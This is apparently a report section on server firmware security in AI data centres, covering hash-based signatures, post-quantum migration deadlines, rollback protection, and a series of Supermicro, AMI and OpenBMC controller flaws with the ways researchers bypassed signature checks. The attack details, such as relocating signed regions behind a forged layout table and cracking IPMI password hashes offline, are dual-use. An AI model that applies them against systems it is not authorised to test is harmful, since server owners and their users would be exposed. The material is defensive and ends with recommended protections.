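LMS builds signatures from repeated hashing. Before signing a digit between 0 and 15, the signer chooses a random secret, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. The signer then signs the digit 6, for example, by revealing the value after six hashes. The verifier hashes that value nine more times and checks that the result matches the published one. Anyone could hash the revealed value once more to forge a 7, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls as the digit rises, and forging the lower checksum would require reversing a hash.

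A complete signature uses dozens of these chains, and each set of chains is safe for only one message, so LMS prepares many sets and combines their hashes into a tree, whose top hash serves as the public key. If the manufacturer uses the same set twice, for example after restoring a signing machine from a backup, an attacker may be able to combine the two signatures into a forgery. NIST requires manufacturers to generate these signatures in dedicated hardware and to prevent reuse. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that doesn't require the signer to track which sets have been used, but its signatures are larger and CNSA 2.0 does not include it.

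### US deadlines

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, sets deadlines for agencies outside national security, the first of which is less than a month away.

| Date | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| 2030 | Agencies phase out equipment that cannot support them | National security systems |
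| End of 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment | Other federal agencies' high-value and high-impact systems |
| End of 2030 | Compliance with NIST's standards, including post-quantum ones | Federal contractors, under a rule that the order tells regulators to propose |
| 2031 | Full use of quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| End of 2031 | Post-quantum digital signatures | Other federal agencies' high-value and high-impact systems |

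The agency deadlines do not apply to a private AI data centre with no government work. They may still affect what it can buy, since manufacturers have a reason to design one chip for both markets. The NSA advises owners of national security systems to list the algorithms their equipment uses to check firmware and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

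In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased AI models. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

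The statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect boot signatures. If they made RSA or elliptic-curve signatures easier to forge, devices with those algorithms fixed in ROM would be among the hardest to repair. Weaknesses confined to other kinds of cryptography might not affect these devices at all. When the US government issued a related warning three days earlier, officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

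Anthropic has separately published results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. They include a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks, but at the sizes in NIST's standards it needs vastly more computation than the best of them, according to the CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

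The cryptographers expect further improvements to the attack but still recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, because much smaller quantum computers would break existing public-key systems. They encourage combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. Operators cannot quickly replace a scheme stored in ROM, so a chip maker who wants to protect the first boot check against one scheme being broken has to build in two, such as LMS and ML-DSA, and require both signatures from the start.

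## How firmware updates are signed, and how the checks have failed

The roots of trust described above must accept new firmware without accepting an attacker's. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), sets two conditions for an update. It is authentic if the device can verify who made it and that nobody has changed it since, normally by checking the manufacturer's signature. It is authorised if the owner has given permission to install it, normally through an administrator's account. A BMC that checks only for permission will install any firmware uploaded by someone with the administrator's password.

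### From the signing system to the device

A typical update goes through these stages:

1. The manufacturer assembles an image, a single file divided into regions such as the boot loader, the kernel and the file system.
2. The manufacturer adds a manifest, which describes the contents. Caliptra's has a preamble, descriptors for the manufacturer's public keys, a header and a table of contents, according to CHIPS Alliance (2024).
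3. A signing system, ideally separate from the machines that build the code, hashes the contents and signs the result with the manufacturer's private key.
4. The operator downloads the file and sends it to the device, for example through the BMC's Redfish interface.
5. The device checks the signature before it finishes the installation. It can check the image in memory and then write it to flash, or write it to a spare region of flash, check it there and only then make that region active.
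6. The new firmware takes effect at a restart. A device with secure boot checks the firmware again as it loads.
7. Once the new version works, the device or the operator updates the recovery copy as well.

A manifest usually names the manufacturer and the type of device, so that nobody installs an image for the wrong model. These names are not evidence of where the image came from. IETF's *RFC 9124*, which covers manifests for small connected devices, warns that trust in a vendor must be based on a cryptographic key, not an identifier.

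Regenscheid notes that the machine distributing the updates does not have to be trusted, because each device checks its own update. An attacker who takes over that machine can withhold updates but should not be able to install their own code. This matters in a large server, where one tool delivers firmware to many devices. For a DGX GB200 system, NVIDIA lists separate files for the BMC, the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 cards, the switches' firmware and logic chips, and the power shelves.

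The check at installation and the check at boot catch different attacks. The installation check stops a malicious file that arrives through the official update path, but it does not detect changes made directly to the flash chip. The boot check should detect those changes. On its own, though, it would let a bad image replace a good one and leave the device unable to start, so the device also needs a recovery copy. According to NVIDIA's release notes for the DGX H100 and H200, BMC release 23.09.20 enabled a "background copy" for the external root of trust.

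### Protect, detect and recover

NIST published the final version of Regenscheid's draft as Special Publication 800-193 in May 2018. Manufacturers often cite it when they describe their roots of trust. *Signed Recovery*, a guide to EDK II's security features, matches each of the publication's three principles to a mechanism on Intel hosts.

| Principle | Main requirements in the 2017 draft | Mechanism on an Intel host |
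|---|---|---|
| Protect | The device installs only signed updates, and no other route to its flash exists except for someone physically present | Signed UEFI updates and Intel BIOS Guard |
| Detect | The device verifies firmware before running it, and an attack on that firmware does not disable the check | Intel Boot Guard and a check of the remaining UEFI firmware |
| Recover | The device can restore an authentic copy, and an attack on the active firmware does not make recovery impossible | EDK II's signed recovery |

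The protection requirements also cover the public key the device uses to check updates. An attacker who replaced that key could sign firmware that the device would accept, so only a signed update or someone physically at the machine may change it. A remote console does not count as physical presence, because malware could imitate it.

A device without its own root of trust may rely on another device, if that device meets the requirements. This is how external chips guard a BMC's flash.

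If the recovery copy contains the flaw that let the attacker in, restoring it leaves the device open to the same attack. Restoring it also overwrites the malicious firmware, which investigators may need as evidence, so the draft advises keeping a copy of the attacked image where practical.

A claim to follow the standard can mean any of three things. Under the draft, a platform is "protected" if its critical devices meet the protection requirements, "recoverable" if they can detect corruption and repair it, and "resilient" only if they do all of this. A buyer has to ask which level a product achieves, and for which of its chips.

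### Rollback protection

An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. To keep it out, manufacturers give each release a security version number (SVN), which they raise when they want devices to be able to refuse earlier releases. The device stores a minimum and accepts an image only if

SVN of the image ≥ stored minimum

In an example from CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a device runs firmware with SVN 10, and its stored minimum is 7. The operator can still roll back to firmware with SVN 7 to 9, and chooses when to raise the minimum permanently. The table shows what changes if the operator raises it to 10.

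| Stored minimum | Image with SVN 6 | Image with SVN 9 | Image with SVN 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The protection fails if an attacker can lower the minimum version number. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of common security weaknesses, therefore recommends storing the version number in hardware such as fuses. Software can change a fuse bit from 0 to 1 but never back to 0, as NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* explains for the company's Jetson computer modules. In a simple scheme, the number of 1s gives the minimum, so a ten-bit field storing 7 contains 0001111111. Raising the minimum to 10 turns the remaining zeros into ones, and it can't be raised again after that. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's firmware a 128-bit field, which would allow 128 increases under this scheme.

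Fuses also rule out some legitimate downgrades. Suppose the release with SVN 10 makes network cards drop out of long training runs. An operator who has left the minimum SVN at 7 can return to the previous release, but one who has raised it to 10 cannot, because not even the manufacturer can restore the fuses. The manufacturer would have to rebuild the older code, add the security fix and sign it with SVN 10 or higher. A replacement part can cause a similar problem if its minimum is higher than the SVN of the firmware that the rest of the fleet runs.

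If an operator raises the minimum security version number (SVN) above 9 while the recovery copy is still at SVN 9, the device should refuse that copy when it is needed. It is safer to test the new release, update the recovery copy and then raise the minimum. Operators also have to control who can raise the minimum, since an attacker could set it above the SVN of every existing release and make the device reject them all.

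Some products make rollback protection optional. Lenovo's *Firmware Anti-Rollback* describes a BMC setting that takes effect immediately and covers the BMC, UEFI and programmable logic. This avoids the irreversibility of fuses, but anyone with enough rights on the BMC can presumably switch the protection off before installing an old release. Caliptra has a fuse that disables its version check, so a buyer should confirm that the supplier has not set it. Some devices, such as BlueField-3 cards, report the state of their rollback protection, so a verifier can check it remotely.

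### Supermicro's layout tables

Supermicro signs its BMC firmware with 4,096-bit RSA and SHA-512, but the signature check has been bypassed without breaking either algorithm. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), a Binarly report, describes how the BMC validates an uploaded image. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is running and the signature from the new image. It then reads a table inside the new image that lists the image's regions, joins the signed regions and hashes them. If the signature matches the hash, the BMC installs the image.

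The BMC relied on the table before establishing that it was genuine. Suppose Supermicro has signed H(A ‖ B ‖ C), the hash of three firmware regions. An attacker can place intact copies of those regions elsewhere in the file, edit the table to point to the copies, and put other code in the locations from which the BMC boots. The signature check still passes because the genuine regions are in the file, but the BMC will boot the attacker's code.

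To install the altered image, an attacker needed administrator rights on the BMC or, according to Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025), on the host. Bare-metal tenants already have administrator rights on the host. An attacker without an account could try to trick an administrator into installing the image. Once it was installed, the attacker kept control of the BMC even after restarts and could reach the host from there.

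NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. On the affected boards, the BMC searched the uploaded file for the table and used the first one it found, so an attacker could put a false table ahead of the real one. The same team found two memory errors, CVE-2024-10238 and CVE-2024-10239, in the code that reads the table. The code used sizes and counts from the file without checking them, so an attacker could use a crafted image to take over the BMC while it was checking that image.

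**CVE-2025-7937** is a bypass of Supermicro's first fix. The fix allowed regions only at approved positions and restricted which regions the table could mark as signed, but the BMC still used the first table it found. Binarly showed that a false table could satisfy the new rules by listing all the genuine contents as a single approved region, which left the boot loader's normal position free for other code.

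**CVE-2025-6198** affects other Supermicro boards, which use a second kind of table that has a fixed position and lists only signed regions. These boards run the check in OP-TEE, an environment isolated from the BMC's Linux system. But the code in OP-TEE accepted the table's entries without validating them, so the same kind of attack worked. On an X13SEM-F board, Binarly altered part of the BMC's Linux kernel and installed the modified firmware.

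This flaw also defeated the board's root of trust, which should have caught the altered kernel at the next start. Ivanov found that the BMC verified only its boot loader at start-up, so only the check at installation protected the kernel. Binarly had earlier found that these boards used test keys to validate parts of the image during boot, a mistake similar to PKfail. Supermicro replied that additional code authenticated the image with production keys, but CVE-2025-6198 showed that this code could also fail.

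**CVE-2025-12006.** In September 2025 Supermicro released fixes for both kinds of table. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly bypassed these fixes. For the first kind, the BMC now required the table to be in its normal position and some listed region to cover that position. That region did not have to be signed, so the hash could still leave out a false table. Supermicro had also removed the checks it added in January.

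**CVE-2025-12007** is a flaw in the September fix for the second kind of table. The fix required a listed region to cover the table's starting position, but not the whole table, so an attacker could still change most of the table. Binarly's advisory BRLY-2025-024, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, attributes the flaw to the incomplete fix for CVE-2025-6198. Binarly reported it on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later and disclosed it in mid-January 2026.

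The advisory also reports that the X13SEM-F accepted a downgrade from its latest firmware to version 01.03.47, which contains CVE-2025-6198. An attacker could therefore have installed that genuine older release and exploited CVE-2025-6198 without knowing about the newer flaw.

The versions below are those that Binarly tested. The last column counts the products in Supermicro's bulletins, rounded to the nearest ten.

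| Flaw | Board tested | Vulnerable version | Version with fix | Fix released | Products listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | 01.05.15 | 01.06.17 | January 2025 | – |
| CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | 01.06.17 | 01.07.09 | September 2025 | 30 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | 01.03.47 | 01.05.02 | September 2025 | 100 |
| CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | 01.07.09 | 01.08.08 | January 2026 | 40 |
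| CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | 01.05.02 | 01.06.10 | January 2026 | 80 |

Supermicro's September bulletin gives slightly earlier version numbers for that month's fixes. For CVE-2024-10237 and the two memory errors, Binarly scanned its firmware collection and found hundreds of affected products. The lists include boards for GPU servers, such as the X12DPG-OA6. The January lists add boards such as the X13DEG-QT, so an operator who checked the September lists has to check again. The H12DSG-CPU6-TI036 is in both September lists but neither January list, and the bulletins give no reason.

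### What the January 2026 fixes changed

For the first kind of table, the BMC now requires the table it reads to be the one the signature covers, with a fixed position and size. For the second kind, it accepts signed regions at only two positions, so an attacker can't move the genuine contents elsewhere. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that the fixes work.

The new code also blocks downgrades, but only as a side effect, because older images place their regions at positions it no longer allows. Supermicro still signs with the same key, so the old images' signatures remain valid. In *Broken Trust*, a Binarly conference talk, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) warn that downgrades could become possible again. A version counter would give more lasting protection because it does not depend on an image's layout.

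On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro put the new check in the BMC's Linux system, while the older check runs in OP-TEE. An attacker who already has root access to Linux might be able to skip the new check. The fix should therefore stop an attacker who has only a BMC administrator's account, but it is weaker against one who has broken into Linux and wants to keep that access.

Supermicro credited Binarly and rated the four later flaws 7.2 out of 10 because it assumed an attacker needs high privileges. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored CVE-2025-12007 at 8.4, assuming local access but no privileges (CVE Program, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2026). Supermicro was not aware of any malicious use, but Binarly has since published its test images, which puts boards without the January firmware at greater risk. Some of these boards need an intermediate release before they can install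 the fix.

The repairs took a year and three rounds of updates. Supermicro says its root of trust follows NIST SP 800-193 and includes secure boot, secure updates, automatic recovery and rollback prevention. The X13SEM-F did not match that description, because it accepted altered firmware, ran an altered kernel and allowed downgrades.

Binarly advises administrators to download firmware only from Supermicro and compare its hash with the published one. This protects an honest administrator from a fake file, but doesn't stop an attacker from uploading one directly. A BMC that is already compromised is harder to repair, because its existing firmware both checks and installs the update. Compromised firmware can report an update without installing it, as the iLOBleed malware did. An operator who suspects a compromise needs to read or rewrite the flash chip from outside the BMC.

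### Checksums and replaceable keys

Supermicro at least had a working signature algorithm. In his 2026 survey, Moore found update and restore paths at other manufacturers with weaker checks or none. He identifies the manufacturers only by letter:

- Vendor A's update path appeared to have only a CRC32, a 32-bit checksum.
- Vendor C's BMC calculated a CRC32 when restoring a saved configuration, then ignored the result.
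- Vendor E's BMC checked an RSA signature, but read the public key from a file that an attacker could replace.
- Vendor F's verification code had a memory overflow that an attacker could trigger with a crafted file.

A CRC32 checksum detects accidental damage to a file, such as from an interrupted download. It involves no secret, so anyone who changes the file can calculate a new checksum. According to Moore's history of the field, the security company Eclypsium found in 2019 that some BMC updates relied on CRC32.

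Vendor C's flaw, CVE-2026-65221, involves the configuration archive that administrators use to save and restore a BMC's settings, rather than the firmware update path. Moore found that an altered archive could put a file where the BMC would run it with full privileges at start-up. A reset did not remove the file. The attack left the firmware unchanged, so a verifier that compared only firmware hashes would probably not detect it.

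The archive had many layers of encryption, encoding and compression, and Moore argues that such layers lead developers to trust the contents too much. If every unit contains the same encryption key, anyone who extracts the key from one unit can make an archive that all the others will accept. Moore rated this flaw medium risk and confirmed it on about four generations of the product.

Moore surveyed 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, largely with the help of AI models. He reduced 620 leads to 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high risk. He could test only nine physical servers, from two vendors, so he based many of the findings on decompiled code or emulation. For Vendor A, he reports that he saw no signature check, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack. He also found that moving from root access on a BMC to its firmware was harder than getting root access, which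 suggests that signature checks slow attackers down on many products.

### Design rules

Most of these failures come from decisions about what to sign and when to check it, so better algorithms would not have prevented them. A few rules would have:

- The device should not take the layout from an unverified file. It can use a layout fixed in its own code, or verify the signature on the table before reading it. Supermicro's X12STL-F board has fixed regions, and Binarly found that this protected it from CVE-2024-10237.
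- The hash should cover every byte that the device will write and later run. Hashing the whole image except the signature is the simplest way to achieve this, and leaves no spare space in which to hide altered or relocated code.
- The code that runs before the signature check should be as small as possible and should check every length it reads. The two memory errors that NVIDIA's team found and Vendor F's overflow were all in code that handled unverified files.
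- The public key should be in read-only memory or fuses, or in storage that only a signed update can change. Manufacturers also have to keep test keys out of products.
- Secure boot should continue past the boot loader to the kernel and file system, so that one mistake in the update check is not enough. The X12STL-F shows the opposite gap. Its update check was sound, but its root of trust was off even though the BMC chip supports one, and Binarly could run untrusted firmware by rewriting the flash chip by hand.
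- A configuration archive that can add programs or scripts needs the same protection as firmware. Regenscheid's draft makes authentication of configuration data optional, so a manufacturer could follow it closely and still leave this path open.
- Rollback protection should rest on a version number that the signature covers and a minimum that an attacker cannot lower.

Manufacturers also need to test fixes against the general fault, not just the reported example. Supermicro's first two rounds of fixes each blocked the image that researchers had submitted, but each time Binarly then built another that passed. A test that automatically moves, splits and relabels regions and confirms that the BMC rejects every result might have found all five layout flaws before release.

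## The baseboard management controller as a way into the server

An attacker can use a stolen password or a flaw in the BMC's login code to control the host through the BMC's ordinary features, without altering its firmware. Secure boot on the BMC addresses tampering with the code in its flash memory, not this kind of misuse.

### How a BMC starts

The AST2600, from the Taiwanese chip company ASPEED, is a common BMC processor in current servers. Moore ran firmware from four manufacturers on an emulated version of it. Many controllers of this kind run OpenBMC, an open-source Linux system for BMCs. If the manufacturer has enabled every check, the controller starts as follows:

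1. When the server receives mains power, the chip runs code in ROM. This code reads the chip's one-time-programmable memory, where the manufacturer has permanently stored a public key and a setting that turns verification on.
2. The ROM code copies a small first boot loader from flash into memory inside the chip and checks its signature with the key. It does not run a loader that fails.
3. The first boot loader sets up the main memory, then verifies and starts the main boot loader, U-Boot.
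4. U-Boot verifies the Linux kernel with a key that is part of U-Boot itself.
5. The kernel opens the root file system, which contains the web server, the IPMI service and the controller's other programs. To verify it, the manufacturer can use dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of data against a tree of hashes as the kernel reads it. The hash at the top of the tree has to come from something U-Boot has already verified.

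All of these checks are optional. ASPEED ships the chip with verification off, and the server manufacturer has to write the key and the setting into the one-time-programmable memory to turn it on. The older AST2400 and AST2500 have no such check in ROM. OpenBMC has separate build settings for signing the boot loaders and the kernel. The root file system check is the most likely to be missing, because OpenBMC's standard build does not include it. Supermicro's X13SEM-F did not even verify the kernel at start-up.

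Two gaps can remain even with all five steps in place. OpenBMC keeps its settings in a writable layer on top of the read-only file system. If this layer covers the whole file system, a program stored in it runs instead of the verified program with the same name. U-Boot reads its boot command and kernel options from a writable area of flash, unless the manufacturer has fixed them in signed code.

The checks also run rarely. A BMC does not restart when the host does, so months can pass between one verification and the next.

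### The channels between the BMC and the host

Moore lists five internal connections between a BMC and its host and concludes that "neither endpoint authenticates the other". The table covers these five and two other routes, the host's flash chip and a shared network port.

| Channel | Direction | What it allows | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPMI system interface, or KCS | Host to BMC | Adding accounts, changing passwords, installing firmware | None beyond administrator rights on the host |
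| HPE's internal mailbox, CHIF | Host to BMC | Full Redfish administration | None beyond administrator rights on the host |
| Memory bridges in ASPEED chips | Host to BMC | Reading and writing the BMC's memory | None, unless firmware has turned the bridges off |
| Virtual keyboard, USB media and start-up drives | BMC to host | Typing at the console, booting an image | A BMC login for a remote user, but none between BMC and host |
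| Memory access over PCIe | BMC to host | Reading and writing host memory | None, though the host can restrict it |
| Connection to the host's flash chip | BMC to host | Changing UEFI firmware and settings | A BMC login for a remote user, but none between BMC and host |
| Shared network port | Network to BMC | Reaching the BMC's login services through the host's network cable | A BMC login |

The system interface is the easiest route to the controller for an intruder on the host. An IPMI command sent over the network has the privilege level of its login session, but a command from the host has no session, and OpenBMC gives it administrator rights. OpenBMC has a filter that limits the host to an approved list of commands, but the manufacturer or operator has to enable it. Lenovo's controllers let the owner set the privilege level for commands from the host.

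The memory bridges became widely known in 2019 through Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260), which *Opening up the Baseboard Management Controller* cites as an example of a requested feature that created a vulnerability. ASPEED built the bridges into the silicon, so firmware can disable them but not remove them. In a companion talk, Moore says that the AST2600 also ships with them enabled, and that an attacker may be able to undo the protection later.

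A BMC's access to host memory varies greatly between products. HPE's iLO 4 can address a 16-megabyte window of host memory without any software on the host. In 2019 researchers used this to recover encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. Moore found ASPEED chips harder to use this way. The AST2500 can reach only the first 4 gigabytes of host memory, and the host's IOMMU, which limits the memory that each device may access, can block it. On the AST2600 he found a way to write to host memory but not to read it. A compromised BMC therefore does not automatically let an attacker copy model weights out of the host's memory, although the attacker may get them by changing what the host boots.

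A simpler problem is that some motherboards connect the BMC to the network through the host's network card, which puts the BMC on the host's switch port and behind access rules written for the host. The same hardware often also supports a dedicated port for the BMC, and an IPMI command switches between the two. On Dell, Lenovo and Cisco controllers this command requires an administrator account, but on Huawei controllers an operator account is enough.

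Dan Farmer, who published early research on IPMI, wrote that a BMC can take full control of a host that cannot observe it. He also warned that a compromised server has full access to the private management network. An intruder can therefore move from one host to its BMC, and from there try to break into the BMCs of other servers.

### How control of a BMC changes what the host boots

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes an attack of this kind, which the company's offensive security team carried out from a BMC running AMI firmware. Through the remote console, the team edited the options that the boot loader passes to the host's kernel and got a command line on the host without a host password. Secure Boot was off on this machine, but the team notes that an attacker could have used the BMC to turn it off in the UEFI settings if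 no password protected them.

The team also found an interface that let the BMC write directly to the host's flash chip. They used it to change the stored UEFI settings and confirmed that this disabled Secure Boot. Boot Guard and Platform Secure Boot would not necessarily prevent this, because they verify firmware code, and these settings are data that the firmware must be able to change.

An attacker can also leave Secure Boot on, because a host with the default certificates will boot a standard Linux installation image from the BMC's virtual USB drive. The attacker can then read and alter any unencrypted disk. In NVIDIA's test, the disk was unencrypted and still contained old firmware update files, which the team used to study the BMC further. Replacing Microsoft's certificates with the operator's own would block the installation image, but only while the attacker cannot change the Secure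 Boot settings.

Dell's servers have another way in, through virtual drives that the BMC presents to the host's firmware before the operating system loads. The host runs Dell's management software from these drives, and Moore points out that a compromised BMC could supply different contents. Host Secure Boot should still block an unsigned UEFI program on such a drive.

Measured boot would reveal most of these changes, but a verifier that compares only PCRs 0 and 7 would reliably detect only that Secure Boot had been disabled, because a different boot image shows up in PCR 4 and kernel options edited in GRUB show up in PCR 8.

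Even low-privilege BMC accounts can be dangerous. The firmware's command tables list choosing the boot device as an operator-level command on 25 of the 26 products for which Moore has data. They list the host's serial console at the lowest privilege level on 19 of 22 products. A device may enforce stricter levels than its tables list.

### iLOBleed and CVE-2024-54085

By 2018, criminals were using BMCs to get into servers and install the JungleSec ransomware. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, which put malicious code in the firmware of the iLO 4, the BMC in older HPE servers. It had been in place since about 2020 and could wipe the host's disks on command. The iLO 4 had no hardware check on its firmware at start-up. HPE added one in the next generation, iLO 5.

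CVE-2024-54085 is a login flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. MegaRAC receives Redfish requests from the host over an internal network link and trusts them more than requests from outside. It identified host requests by values in the HTTP headers, which the sender controls. An attacker who could reach the Redfish interface could therefore pass off a remote request as one from the host and gain full administrative rights without a password.

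Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists the flaw's possible effects, including altered firmware, physical damage from excessive voltage, and endless restarts that operators could stop only by going to the machine. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. It had reported a login bypass through forged HTTP headers in the same product in 2023, so AMI's earlier fix had not removed the underlying mistake of trusting header values.

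On 25 June 2025 CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, according to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA lists a flaw only if there is evidence that attackers have used it, but the listing doesn't show how many servers they reached or whether any were in AI data centres.

AMI released a fix, but each manufacturer had to include it in its own firmware. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. Until the updates arrived, operators could protect their BMCs only by restricting who could reach them over the network.

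### Missing protections in BMC firmware

NVIDIA's team found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's firmware and wrote working exploits for nine of them. They worked from a firmware image, without source code. Tereshkin and Zabrocki presented the results at the DEF CON security conference in 2023.

Some of the flaws were basic. The BMC compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first difference, so its response time revealed how much of a guess was right. It encrypted users' passwords but stored the keys next to them. The login code copied unchecked input into a fixed-size area of memory, which let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in.

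The firmware lacked the standard defences that make such memory errors hard to exploit on an ordinary server. It did not randomise where programs sit in memory, stop data from running as code or place guard values next to vulnerable areas. AMI fixed the flaws, and NVIDIA issued its own vulnerability notices at the same time so that its customers could act sooner.

In 2026 the red team at CoreWeave, a GPU cloud provider, found that someone with administrator rights on certain Supermicro boards could insert commands into the BMC's email settings. Supermicro says the BMC's operating system might then run them. Flaws like this let an attacker go beyond the functions the manufacturer offers administrators and take full control of the BMC's Linux system.

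### The OpenBMC flaws of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's implementation of IPMI. The flaws let an attacker bypass the login and raise an account's privileges, but the attacker needs network access to the IPMI service.

In an IPMI 2.0 login, the client and the BMC first agree on algorithms. The client must then name an account and prove that it knows the password before the BMC activates the session. Moore found that several products did not enforce this order or mixed up the data belonging to each step. OpenBMC could check the client's proof against a default key in its own code instead of the account's password. It also allowed a client to reassign an active session.

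In 2021, Google's researchers had found a flaw in the same part of OpenBMC (CVE-2021-39296), rated at the maximum severity of 10. The fix for that flaw is still in the code, but it did not cover the new ones.

Moore found a related mistake by other manufacturers in three separate codebases. At login, the BMC and the client agree whether to encrypt and authenticate later messages. Instead of following that agreement, these BMCs used two markers in each incoming message to decide whether to decrypt or authenticate it. Anyone able to insert a message could leave the markers off, and the BMC would carry out the command with the rights of the logged-in user. CERT/CC had described the same kind of fault in an earlier notice and warned that shared software could spread it across many models.

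OpenBMC matters for AI servers because NVIDIA, Supermicro, Dell and large cloud companies use it or build on it. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* also lists products from HPE, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected by the wider set of findings. runZero is withholding some technical details until manufacturers have had time to respond. Operators need corrected firmware for each model. Until they have it, they can turn off the vulnerable service, IPMI over the network.

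Turning off IPMI does not protect against every OpenBMC flaw. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes CVE-2026-7868, which could let a user with read-only access to the web interface become an administrator. IBM fixed it in firmware FW1110.30. A second flaw in IBM's version, CVE-2026-18849, lets an administrator run code through the firmware update process under certain conditions, according to Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026).

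### How many controllers an attacker could enter

In a 2026 study, Moore searched for new flaws and counted the devices they affect. He unpacked and decompiled 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and had several language models look for errors. The models processed 38 billion tokens in about a month. Moore then tried to refute each lead and tested those he could not refute.

Moore gave eight models the same module from HPE's iLO 4 and tracked 12 possible problems in it. All eight models reported six of them, but only one model reported each of two others, so using several models made a difference. Some models also overstated a problem or described a security check that did not exist.

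The 123 confirmed findings cover 31 vendors, including makers of serial consoles and power equipment. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of them, but four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' products, let an attacker without credentials gain administrator rights.

For the count, Moore scanned devices on the public internet and compared them with an anonymised sample from corporate networks.

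| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to attack without a credential, older flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open to attack without a credential, new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Disclosed a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

Almost every device in the internal sample is a BMC, while the public sample also contains serial console servers, power distribution units and devices that Moore could not classify. It also includes about 27,800 decoys, which researchers and security companies set up to attract attackers. The scanner recorded the decoys but did not test them, so they lower every percentage for the public sample. Without them, the public sample would contain about 97,600 devices, and about 29.5% would be open to attack, almost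 the same share as in the internal sample.

Removing the decoys raises the public figure for the older flaws only to about 2.5%, still well below 8.3%. Moore attributes the lower public rates partly to survivor bias. Attackers quickly find the weakest machines on the internet, so fewer of them remain online and vulnerable.

In the companion talk, Moore gives increases from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% internally, because those figures also count default and weak passwords. These percentages are not estimates for AI data centres, which may manage their BMCs better or worse than the companies in the sample.

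The last row of the table comes from the design of IPMI 2.0. Before the client has proved anything, the BMC replies with

HMAC(password, session numbers ‖ random values ‖ account name)

The client has every input to this formula except the password, so it can test guesses offline without causing any failed logins. The BMC also has to store the password in a recoverable form to calculate the reply.

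A separate scan by the security company Lava in May 2026 supports this part of the study. It found 36,872 public IPMI addresses, 24,650 of which disclosed a password hash, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). BTW Media reports that Lava also recovered the factory passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider, which later fixed the exposure.

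A password hash helps an attacker more when the password has few possible values. Many HPE controllers left the factory with a password of eight random digits, which allows 100 million possibilities, and one GPU can try them all in seconds. Other HPE labels carry eight-character passwords drawn from a set of 34 characters, which allows about 1.8 trillion. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service at 84 organisations with their factory passwords. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware that HPE released for the iLO 4, so current firmware did not mean that the password had been changed.

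### Defences in order of effect

Moore ranks the steps an operator can take. With his two recommendations about Redfish combined, the order is:

1. **Turn off IPMI over the network and use only Redfish.** This stops the hash disclosure and removes the service in which Moore found most of the login flaws.
2. **Disable the IPMI system interface on the host**, along with equivalents such as HPE's. An intruder on the host can then no longer use them to create BMC accounts or replace firmware. Providers of bare-metal servers already do this, according to Moore. Management tools that run on the host and depend on this interface will stop working.
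3. **Give every BMC its own username and password.** An attacker needs a valid username to get a useful hash, and a long random password makes the hash very hard to crack. A password that leaks from one controller also won't open the others.
4. **Put each BMC on its own virtual network where possible.** InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* notes that GPU clouds can connect thousands of servers through shared management networks. Separating them prevents one compromised controller from attacking its neighbours.
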